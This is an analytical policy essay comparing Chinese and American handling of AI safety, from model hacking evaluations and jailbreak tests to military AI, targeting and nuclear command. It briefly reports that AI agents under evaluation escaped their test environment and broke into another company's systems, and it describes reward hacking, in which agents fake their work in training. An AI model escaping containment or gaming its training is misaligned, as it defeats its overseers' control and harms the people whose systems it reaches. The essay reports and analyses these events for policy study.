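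Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, changed its behaviour as its models improved. It released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without publishing any results on hacking ability, resistance to attack or safeguards. It trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find security flaws. In August the company announced that the model was so good at this that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model to look for flaws, in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known security flaws, which was higher than the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

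A Concordia AI researcher said Z.ai's delay was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly delayed releasing a model's weights for safety reasons, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The delay gave defenders some time to find and repair flaws. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the widely used Linux operating system. But the company admitted that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public, and it published them on schedule.

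Other companies have begun to act. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported that Moonshot AI had restricted the use of its Kimi models for offensive hacking and that ByteDance had a new safety department. It also described how DeepSeek reduces "reward hacking", in which an AI agent earns credit in training without doing the task properly. A company would want to fix that even without safety concerns, because an agent that fakes its work is hard to sell. Kimi's restrictions are better evidence of concern about misuse, since some customers would pay for the ability that Moonshot AI limited.

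### What outside tests have found

The American government publishes some of the most detailed tests of Chinese models. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers. They estimated that it matched GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier, in overall ability, and Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in hacking ability.

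CAISI then tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help attackers. The model refused most of the 30 requests CAISI wrote with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the evaluators used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack and showed no obvious malice. It also answered sensitive biology questions in more detail than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so the result measures the model's willingness to answer, not how much it would help someone make a weapon.

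The comparison was somewhat unequal because the American models ran with the extra filters that their companies use for the public, while GLM-5.2 ran without any filters that Z.ai may add to its own service. But an attacker can avoid any such filters by downloading GLM-5.2, so CAISI's set-up was realistic.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran on a newer Chinese model in July 2026. One exercise used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most capable American models built attacks that could run any code on the target in 20 cases on average, but Kimi K3 never did. A second exercise simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and GLM-5.2 completed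 11, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either exercise.

These tests put Chinese models some months behind. CAISI had placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models after testing it in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A separate UK AISI analysis in July put the best open models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. The lag gives Chinese developers an excuse for doing less about safety, because weaker models are less dangerous and people have already seen what stronger ones can do. That excuse disappears if they catch up, and within weeks of these reports Z.ai described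 GLM-5.3 as close to the American frontier.

CAISI has an interest in the results. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous, according to CAISI. The centre has since become CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. This interest is a reason to distrust the centre's choice of what to publish more than its measurements. It explains its methods in detail, and its favourable finding on GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking doesn't help the American case. UK AISI has less at stake commercially, and its estimate of the lag in hacking overlaps with CAISI's.

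Chinese evaluators have interests too. Concordia AI wants Chinese safety work to be taken seriously, although its finding of stagnation suggests that it does not just flatter developers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), under the industry ministry, built a safety benchmark that includes a model's "appeal for power". In its May 2025 update, CAICT published only results on hallucination, the tendency to make things up, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In 2026 CAICT began new safety assessments for which companies could choose to register, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If a ministry that promotes an industry tests only volunteers and keeps the most worrying results private, the public learns little about the dangers.

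### Concern, diplomacy or a few worried experts?

The scientists' concern looks genuine. Yao and Zeng have raised it for years, and Yao gave his starkest warning at a conference in Shanghai, where it could embarrass Chinese companies as well as foreign ones.

The leadership's views are harder to judge. CnAISDA has an English website, and its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese, as we might expect if the government wanted to be included in foreign meetings. But the plenum decision and the Politburo session were instructions to Chinese officials, and a government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have had less reason to include the subject in them.

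The experts may be sincere but have little power. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that many academic debates about AI governance seemed to have limited influence on policy. Even some specialists close to the state don't share the alarm. Concordia AI reports that a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. But Xi used the experts' vocabulary in July 2026, and Zhou's group gives them a place among the bodies that write standards and enforce security. Their influence has grown, but so far it has mostly changed what the government says.

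The four tests of self-interested adoption help separate these explanations. No treaty obliged China to publish its frameworks, but CnAISDA would probably not exist without the British and American institutes, so China is partly imitating other countries. Chinese warnings also became stronger after Trump revoked the American order on AI safety in January 2025, but this is not good evidence of independent concern because the warnings required no sacrifice.

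The other two tests give weaker results. Z.ai's delay is the clearest case of a Chinese company giving up something to reduce a catastrophic risk, but it was voluntary and lasted only two weeks. Enforcement against catastrophic risks hardly exists. The CAC can withdraw a chatbot that slanders the Party, but no published rule lets it stop a model for crossing one of Shanghai's red lines.

China's leaders appear to take catastrophic AI risks seriously enough to study them and prepare for emergencies, but not yet seriously enough to slow the country's AI companies. A specialist interviewed in May 2026 for ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* similarly said that the subject had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that leaders "haven't made up their mind" about it. A rule requiring developers to test unreleased models for dangerous abilities and report the results would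 be strong evidence that they had.

### American conduct by the same measure

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| National leaders' public position | Growing warnings since 2024 | Emphasis on opportunity since 2025 |
| Company safety policies with risk thresholds | Rare | Published by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Access to the strongest models | Mostly open to download | Mostly closed, with extra limits on hacking tools |
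| Government testing for catastrophic risks | By state-backed institutes, on a voluntary basis | By a federal centre, under voluntary agreements |
| National law requiring such tests | None | None |

American companies do more about catastrophic AI risks than Chinese companies, though the American government says less about them than China's does. At the Paris summit where CnAISDA appeared, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The federal testing centre survived the change of government but depends on companies' agreement. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the Five Eyes intelligence allies warned in June 2026 that AI models would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months, while infighting in Washington was slowing preparations. Some states have gone further than the federal government.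 A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The American companies' own measures go further. Google DeepMind published the third version of its policy on dangerous capabilities in September 2025 and updated it in April 2026 (Flynn, King and Dragan 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). OpenAI and Anthropic have placed lasting limits on who can use their models' strongest hacking abilities, whereas Z.ai's limit ended when it published its model's weights, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out. The American companies have lost customers because of these limits but have kept them even while Chinese competitors gave similar abilities away. They have a better record than any Chinese developer of accepting losses for safety and of keeping limits when a rival relaxes its own. However, such limits are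 easier to keep for a company that sells access to a closed model, because keeping the weights private also protects its business.

Strict policies have not made American laboratories safe. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Leading American models could not help Hugging Face investigate because of their safeguards, so it used GLM-5.2, whose weak safeguards allow it to help defenders as well as attackers.

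Neither the US nor China has yet forced its own developers to accept a large delay for safety. According to Axios, the Trump administration appeared in August 2026 to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so such a rule could reduce a real danger while placing most of the burden on China.

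## Do armed forces insist on reliable AI for their own sake?

The American and Chinese armed forces buy AI to find targets, steer drones and plan operations. Officers who rely on a faulty system may lose a battle or be killed, so the armed forces have a reason to demand reliable AI even if they don't care about ethics or treaties.

A weapon can fail the army that owns it in three main ways. It may not work, as when a drone trained to recognise tanks in summer misses them in snow. It may attack its own side. Or its operators may lose control of it, so that it attacks something nobody chose or carries on after an order to stop. An army whose weapon has any of these problems might be better off with an older, more reliable one.

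### How testing and human authority help

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, contains the fullest public rules on preventing such failures. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may track targets, rank them and steer itself, but it attacks only targets an operator has selected. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad.

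Testing is mostly meant to catch weapons that don't work. Engineers check that the hardware and software meet their specifications, and that the system does what soldiers need. Testers then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, for instance by jamming it or putting out decoys. They test it again after important changes, because an update that helps a drone recognise trucks might break a safety feature. They also have to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, so that a fault discovered during a war can be fixed before the war ends.

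Limits on time and place help protect friendly troops. The weapon must complete its attack within the period and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator. A drone that may attack only inside one valley for twenty minutes can't hit a friendly unit in the next valley, however badly it recognises vehicles.

To keep a weapon under command, designers give operators a clear way to switch it off and displays that show what it is doing, and they protect it against hackers. Testers look for unplanned behaviour. A person's authority to launch or recall the weapon is a further safeguard, but only if that person has enough time and information to reject the machine's recommendation. Human approval can become a formality because people tend to accept a computer's recommendations without checking them, which researchers call automation bias.

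Armies still accept some risk of failure, because a weapon that never fires is safe but useless. Under the directive, minimising failure means cutting unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

How much failure an army will accept depends partly on a weapon's price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $100,000 missile hits its target 95% of the time and a $2,000 drone hits it 50% of the time. The missile costs about $105,000 per hit and the drone $4,000, so an army can reasonably buy the drones and accept the misses. It can't as easily accept drones that attack its own troops. Cheap weapons therefore weaken the demand for machines that always work much more than the demand for machines that never attack their owners.

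Reliability can also conflict with human control. An enemy can disable a remotely piloted drone by jamming its radio link. A drone that chooses its own targets doesn't need the link, so it is more likely to complete its mission, but nobody can call it back. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone could already find and select targets by itself. An army that wants weapons to work under jamming may decide that relying on an operator makes them less reliable.

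### What Chinese specialists worry about

Chinese military writers have worried about all three kinds of failure. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to using it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12.

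Many of these writers described AI as fragile, hard to explain and hard to control. They feared that an enemy could deceive a neural network, and that a system might kill civilians, fire on friendly forces or start a war by mistake. They also argued that AI needs to be reliable because soldiers who don't trust a system will use it badly or not at all.

They were also unhappy with Chinese testing, because China lacked standards for testing intelligent weapons and good experiments were expensive and sometimes dangerous. No one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might encounter. Some writers wanted manufacturers and network suppliers to test each part before engineers combined them. But a drone that flies well alone still needs testing as part of a swarm.

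Data was another weakness. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data to train AI on, and its exercises are smaller and less intense than a real war. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data existed only on paper. Others worried that jamming would cut the links to drones, and some of them recommended more autonomy.

The study shows that people in China's defence establishment have thought carefully about unreliable AI, but it does not show how common the concern is, because Bresnick chose the 59 articles for their discussion of obstacles. He also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, since openly criticising the PLA is professionally risky. Many of the writers would not know about secret programmes, and he makes no claim about how influential they were. Nearly all the articles predate ChatGPT. Despite their concerns,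 the writers favoured developing military AI, which they saw as China's best chance of catching up with the United States.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study for RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, as well as senior officers' public statements. It found that the PLA wants AI to improve its "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, by connecting its units and moving data between them. It also found that many PLA decision-makers are starting to see that this will be difficult and that the connections may give an enemy new weaknesses to exploit. Because the study relies on published articles and public statements, it too can't show how carefully the PLA tests the AI it uses.

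### The commander's last word

The PLA's official newspaper insists that people must keep command. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number of articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or the responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. They usually argued that only a person can bear responsibility for a war. Articles defended human command in operational terms more than 20 times as often as in terms of Party control.

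The increase is smaller relative to the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. Articles that mentioned AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, and the share that insisted on the commander's authority rose from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, which accounts for most of the change. The newspaper has kept its position while becoming more enthusiastic about AI, but it has not become much more insistent on that position.

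Lim found the articles with a keyword search for phrases such as "the commander decides", and nobody read and classified each one. Nothing appears in the PLA Daily without official approval, so the counts show what the Central Military Commission is willing to say in public, not what officers believe or do. Officers who say that commanders are irreplaceable may also be defending their own jobs against both algorithms and political officials.

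One experiment fits the official position. In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the PLA's National Defence University had built an "AI commander" that led simulated forces in computer war games. The researchers confined it to the laboratory. An army can learn a lot about how a war might go from such a system without letting it command real forces.

The PLA's purchases suggest greater ambition. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of CSET drew on thousands of PLA procurement requests for a March 2026 article in Foreign Affairs. According to Lim, they found that the PLA was building prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and advising commanders. They suggest that China's leaders may want AI advice partly because they don't fully trust a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Procurement requests show what an army wants, not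 whether the products work. But leaders who buy a machine to make up for poor commanders will not want those commanders to overrule it often. In April 2026 the PLA Daily urged the armed forces to integrate AI faster.

### Purges and bad data

Xi's purges have removed many of the experienced commanders whom the PLA Daily calls irreplaceable. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the military's key leadership posts have permanent holders, while interim officers fill nearly half. He argues that the purges will also make military AI less reliable.

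Officers who have watched their superiors disappear are afraid to report bad news, so they exaggerate their units' readiness or invent exercise results. AI systems then learn from these reports. If a unit reports that 90 of its 100 trucks work when only 60 do, a planning system that relies on the report will load supplies for 90 trucks, however good its software is. The AI therefore reproduces the information problem of autocracy, and its answers may seem more objective than an officer's.

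Lim expects much less damage to systems that learn mainly from sensors, such as a program that tracks submarines, because they don't depend on readiness reports. Systems that advise senior commanders depend on such reports far more, and these are the systems China's leaders seem to want as a remedy for weak officers.

There is some evidence of the false reporting. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules that warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The PLA Daily mentioned data fabrication 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. The newspaper also discusses technical faults in AI data, such as a skewed training set that makes a system fire at secondary targets. But Lim found no article that linked officers' fear of punishment to bad data for AI.

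The rest of the argument is inference. Lim gives no example of a PLA system that gave bad advice because officers had given it false information, though outsiders probably wouldn't hear of one. The newspaper may not mention the connection because officers haven't seen it, or because they can't publish it when Xi ordered the purges. The argument is more plausible because the PLA has no recent wars to provide combat data, so it has to learn from exercises, which officers can fake. If Lim is right, a leadership can sincerely want reliable AI and still make it less reliable by the way it enforces loyalty.

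### The Pentagon's case for speed

An army may also decide that waiting is more dangerous than using faulty AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took this view in his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but did not define alignment or estimate either risk.

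Hegseth wants the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and his memo creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for military contractors, predicts that the new approach will shorten testing and authorisation.

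In terms of the earlier formula, Hegseth thinks more caution would harm the US position in the race by more than the caution is worth. He may well be right about an assistant that helps staff with paperwork, which one of the strategy's seven main projects covers. His view is harder to accept for another of the projects, which develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. The memo ranks speed above alignment without distinguishing between the two projects.

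Experience in the field can replace some formal testing. Hegseth wants to give soldiers the systems, collect their comments within days and update the software quickly. Soldiers will soon notice if an assistant writes bad orders, but they may not notice a rare fault, such as a failure to recognise friendly vehicles in unusual weather, until it kills someone. As with Soviet reactors, a long run without an accident may mean only that the dangerous conditions have not yet occurred.

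On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Their description of its mission emphasises cheap unmanned weapons and "winning the cost exchange", and a force of this kind can tolerate many misses.

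Competition is a reason for faster military AI adoption in both China and the United States. Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* describes a Chinese military that is adopting AI and automation aggressively to gain an edge over the United States. In June 2026, President Trump justified faster American adoption partly by saying that competitors used military AI with little regard for human oversight.

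### Will Directive 3000.09 survive?

Hegseth's memo does not mention Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012, without a treaty requiring it, and revised it in 2023. The text only requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate, and an operator who activates a weapon and then lets it choose its targets may satisfy the rule. Even so, people often take the directive to mean that a human must approve every attack. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said the department maintained in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

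Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops can use them. They don't have to review semi-autonomous weapons, or supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but that waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate testing rules. However, the Barrier Removal Board can apparently waive any of those testing rules that no law requires.

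On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never before had a fixed revision schedule. The update was due by 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. Its intentions are therefore uncertain, and the 2023 text is still the best public guide to its rules.

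NSPM-11 requires military and intelligence AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. It gave officials 120 days to propose standard testing methods, but it also directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". Another provision is meant to prevent any company from disabling or changing, without the government's approval, a system that American forces depend on. Pakistani officials had a similar worry when they suspected that American warhead technology contained a kill switch.

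The new text will have to deal with a continuing disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is, which Tan (2026) describes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A narrower definition would exempt more systems from senior review, even if the testing rules stayed the same.

Congress could protect the directive's main rules by putting them into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would make the review process a legal requirement, so the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive it. Operators would need ways to intervene in an attack or stop it, and the Pentagon would have to record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Democrats proposed most of the text, and the committee's Republican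 majority accepted it. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it assigns weapons checks to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

The directive passes the first of the four tests of self-interested adoption, because the United States adopted it without an agreement. Enforcement is much harder to judge, because outsiders can't see how often officials reject a weapon or require changes. The overdue update should show how much of the directive the Pentagon will keep when its leaders believe a rival is moving faster with fewer restraints.

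### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

AI's part in that strike is still disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings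 by 26 November.

These accounts may be compatible. If a database wrongly listed a school as a military building, software could process the entry as designed and an officer could approve the target. Tests of the software alone would not reveal the mistake. Pace also matters, since a thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people work on targets at once, so each check can take longer than that, but when software proposes targets faster, each one gets less attention unless more people check them.

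Directive 3000.09 might not have applied to Maven, because it excludes autonomous systems that are not themselves weapons, which could include software that only suggests targets to officers. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the software-driven kill chain itself as a weapon system. A House proposal would require guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Either change would close much of this gap. The strike does not appear to have changed any binding rule so far, and NSPM-11, which Trump signed three months after the war began, doesn't mention the strike.

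The Minab strike is a difficult case for the idea that armies will fix dangerous AI for their own sake. If a targeting error had killed 120 American soldiers, commanders would have had a very strong reason to stop using the system until they found the cause. An army that kills foreign children also loses public support and wastes a missile meant for a real target. But most of the harm at Minab fell on foreigners, so self-interest gives a government much less reason to act.

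### Human control of nuclear launch

Leaders have more to fear from unreliable AI in nuclear command than anywhere else. Nobody could undo a mistaken launch, and leaders who let a program order one would be giving up some of the power they guard most closely. A government that put coded locks on its nuclear weapons to restrain its own officers is unlikely to knowingly let software decide whether to launch them.

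On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement isn't binding and has no means of verification. It also required little change from either country, because neither was known to have, or to want, a system that could order a launch by itself. The statement shows that both leaders were willing to publicly endorse a limit that already suited them, but it is only weak evidence that either would accept one that put their country at a real disadvantage in the AI race.

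It also covers only the final decision. Before leaders decide, they need to know whether missiles are coming, how many there are and how they can respond. AI could help interpret satellite images and radar signals, or choose targets. If it wrongly reports an attack and a president has ten minutes to respond, a human still makes the decision, but bases it on the machine's mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, and later explained that a real attack would have involved many more. He could disagree with the system because he had his own idea of what an attack would look like. An officer who has learned to trust a more sophisticated system may find it harder to disagree.

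American rules on AI and nuclear weapons became less clear in 2026. A framework accompanying Biden's 2024 memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance. A defence law of December 2024 still makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's nuclear orders. NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex, which might contain stricter rules. The Senate committee's draft would categorically prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But according to the Arms Control Association, it leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

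Russia's Perimeter system shows why a state might automate part of a nuclear launch for its own security. The Soviet Union put it into service in 1985 because an American attack might kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. The leaders could activate the system in a crisis. It would then use sensors to check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and test whether it could still reach the military high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a protected bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

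Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it, according to *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history by the American journalist David Hoffman. The version they built may have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait to see whether a warning was real. But faulty sensors and a broken communications line could also leave a handful of officers to decide whether to start a nuclear war. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. It uses fixed conditions rather than modern AI, but the same reasons might persuade a government to add AI.

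Chinese specialists have mostly discussed AI in nuclear command as a danger. Writers in Bresnick's sample warned that algorithms are too hard to explain to be used in nuclear command or early warning. Some feared that cyberattacks or autonomous weapons could strike a country's nuclear command systems and cause a crisis. Most of those he cites thought that AI and related technologies could encourage pre-emptive strikes and make escalation harder to control. These are arguments from self-interest, since China would be a likely victim of any resulting war.

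However, China's circumstances may be changing. As long as it kept most warheads apart from their missiles and planned to retaliate only after an attack, its leaders had little use for a machine that could judge a warning in seconds. The Pentagon says China now wants to be able to launch some missiles on warning, before enemy weapons land. Its leaders would then have minutes to decide. The military crisis channel that the two governments agreed to in 2026 could help them check a warning, but only if someone answered in time.

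## How do safety methods pass between rivals?

A faulty Chinese warning system could start a war that kills Americans, so the United States has a selfish reason to want some Chinese systems to work well, and China has the same reason to care about American ones. Most safety methods reach a rival through published research, and others through company policies, technical standards, meetings between experts or official talks. A paper can describe a complete method. Diplomats rarely exchange that much detail, but they can pass on a warning that no company would publish.

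### Published research and free-riding

Safety methods can pass between rivals without negotiation. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described an early form of training from human feedback, and Chinese companies now use such methods to train their chatbots. The Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its tests for catastrophic risks using software that Britain's AI institute had released to the public.

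Martin Chorzempa, who studies China at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, says Chinese laboratories expect to build on American work on alignment and security. This is sensible for a company a few months behind, because by the time its model reaches a given level of ability, an American company has probably seen what goes wrong at that level and may have published part of the fix. Sheehan also notes that technical research on frontier safety has a long history in the United States but is newer in China, though he thinks future breakthroughs in testing may come from there.

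Free-riding, in economics, means benefiting from work that others pay for. It does no harm if the others would have done the work anyway. Suppose a method costs 10 units to develop and prevents 12 units of harm in each country that uses it (the numbers are invented). An American laboratory that counts the benefit to its own country will develop the method, and if it publishes, China can prevent 12 units of harm at almost no cost. But if the method costs 15 units, neither country will develop it alone, although it would prevent 24 units of harm across the two. Even if the method costs only 10, each country may wait for the other to pay for it.

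A company that relies on its rivals' published safety research can also spend what it saves on making its models more capable. This gives American companies a reason to publish less, and a Chinese laboratory that had counted on their papers would then have few specialists of its own to replace that research. Some American methods also don't suit Chinese companies that publish their model weights. Filtering requests and suspending suspicious users works only while a developer runs the model on its own servers. Companies that publish their weights need other safety research, which American companies have less commercial reason to do.

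### The promises copied from Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were voluntary, and Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) finds that the Chinese text is similar to the Seoul text and sometimes identical, and concludes that the Seoul commitments probably inspired it directly.

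| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, during training | Test models by attacking them to find severe threats |
| Thresholds | Define the level of risk that would be intolerable | No equivalent |
| Crossing a threshold | Don't develop or release the model if safeguards can't reduce the risk enough | No equivalent |
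| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources inside the company | Set up an organisation for the security of frontier systems |
| Openness | Publish a safety framework and report what models can and can't do | Report what models can and can't do |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from theft | More comprehensive duties on data and critical infrastructure |
| Open models | No separate clause | Take appropriate safety measures for open-source projects |
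| Research | Study the risks and apply models to global problems | Much the same |

The Chinese companies adopted the duties to test, organise and report, but not the promise to stop. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show it welcomed AI. The companies also adapted the text to their own situation by adding a clause on open models, which suits an industry that publishes most of its weights.

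The organisers of the Seoul summit approached Chinese companies beforehand, but most didn't sign its safety commitments. Seven months later, many made similar promises in a Chinese document, which an industry alliance drew up under the industry ministry's guidance. Singer sees this as part of a pattern, since China also announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023. A rival may accept a foreign practice more readily if it can present it as its own.

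Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, is the most useful signatory to follow because it made both sets of promises. Like the other Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments, it had not published its risk thresholds by late 2025. It released GLM-5.2 without safety results, which is hard to reconcile with either set of promises. It came closer to what it had promised with GLM-5.3, whose weights it delayed by two weeks.

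The Chinese companies have done more on safety where the state made it a condition of doing business. Any company that wants approval for a public chatbot has good reason to follow the national testing standard, but that standard leaves out the severe threats mentioned in the commitments.

The leading American signatories did publish thresholds, but OpenAI said in its April 2025 revision that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause makes a company's commitment depend on how its rivals behave, as a state's cooperation does in the assurance game.

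The Chinese commitments may still lead to law. Singer points out that the same industry alliance made recommendations and organised a pledge in 2019 and 2020, which became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Those rules took effect two to three years later. By December 2026 the newer commitments were two years old and had not led to a binding rule on catastrophic risks, but on that timetable it is too early to conclude that they will not.

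### Standards and unofficial meetings

A technical standard can turn a promise such as "test for severe threats" into a procedure that engineers in both the United States and China can repeat. The main international committee on AI standards has an American secretariat and held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. The Biden administration created legal exemptions that let American companies work with Chinese entities on standards, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). But the two governments compete over standards, because a company gains if the world adopts the method it already uses. International standards also take years to write, while AI models change every few months.

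Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries, passage by passage and in the original languages, to find where the countries already agree. They left out international declarations to see what each country tells its own people, so their result is useful for judging domestic motives. The two sets of documents overlapped at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy. For example, agreement was strong on the need to tell users how a system works, and unreliable systems were a shared concern.

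The comparison has limits. About two-thirds of the documents were Chinese, and the researchers resolved disagreements about how to classify the overlap through discussion, without measuring how often they agreed. They finished the analysis in June 2024, before Trump revoked one of the main American documents, Biden's order on AI, in January 2025. Officials may also mean different things by the same words, as the two senses of *anquan* show.

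Unofficial meetings can help clear up such differences. In these "Track II" dialogues, as diplomats call them, scientists and former officials can explore an idea without committing their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Beijing in 2024 that named specific red lines. For example, an AI system should not copy itself without human approval or deceive its regulators. Sixteen months later, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that also included red lines. The Beijing statement may have influenced it, though American companies had also published similar thresholds by then.

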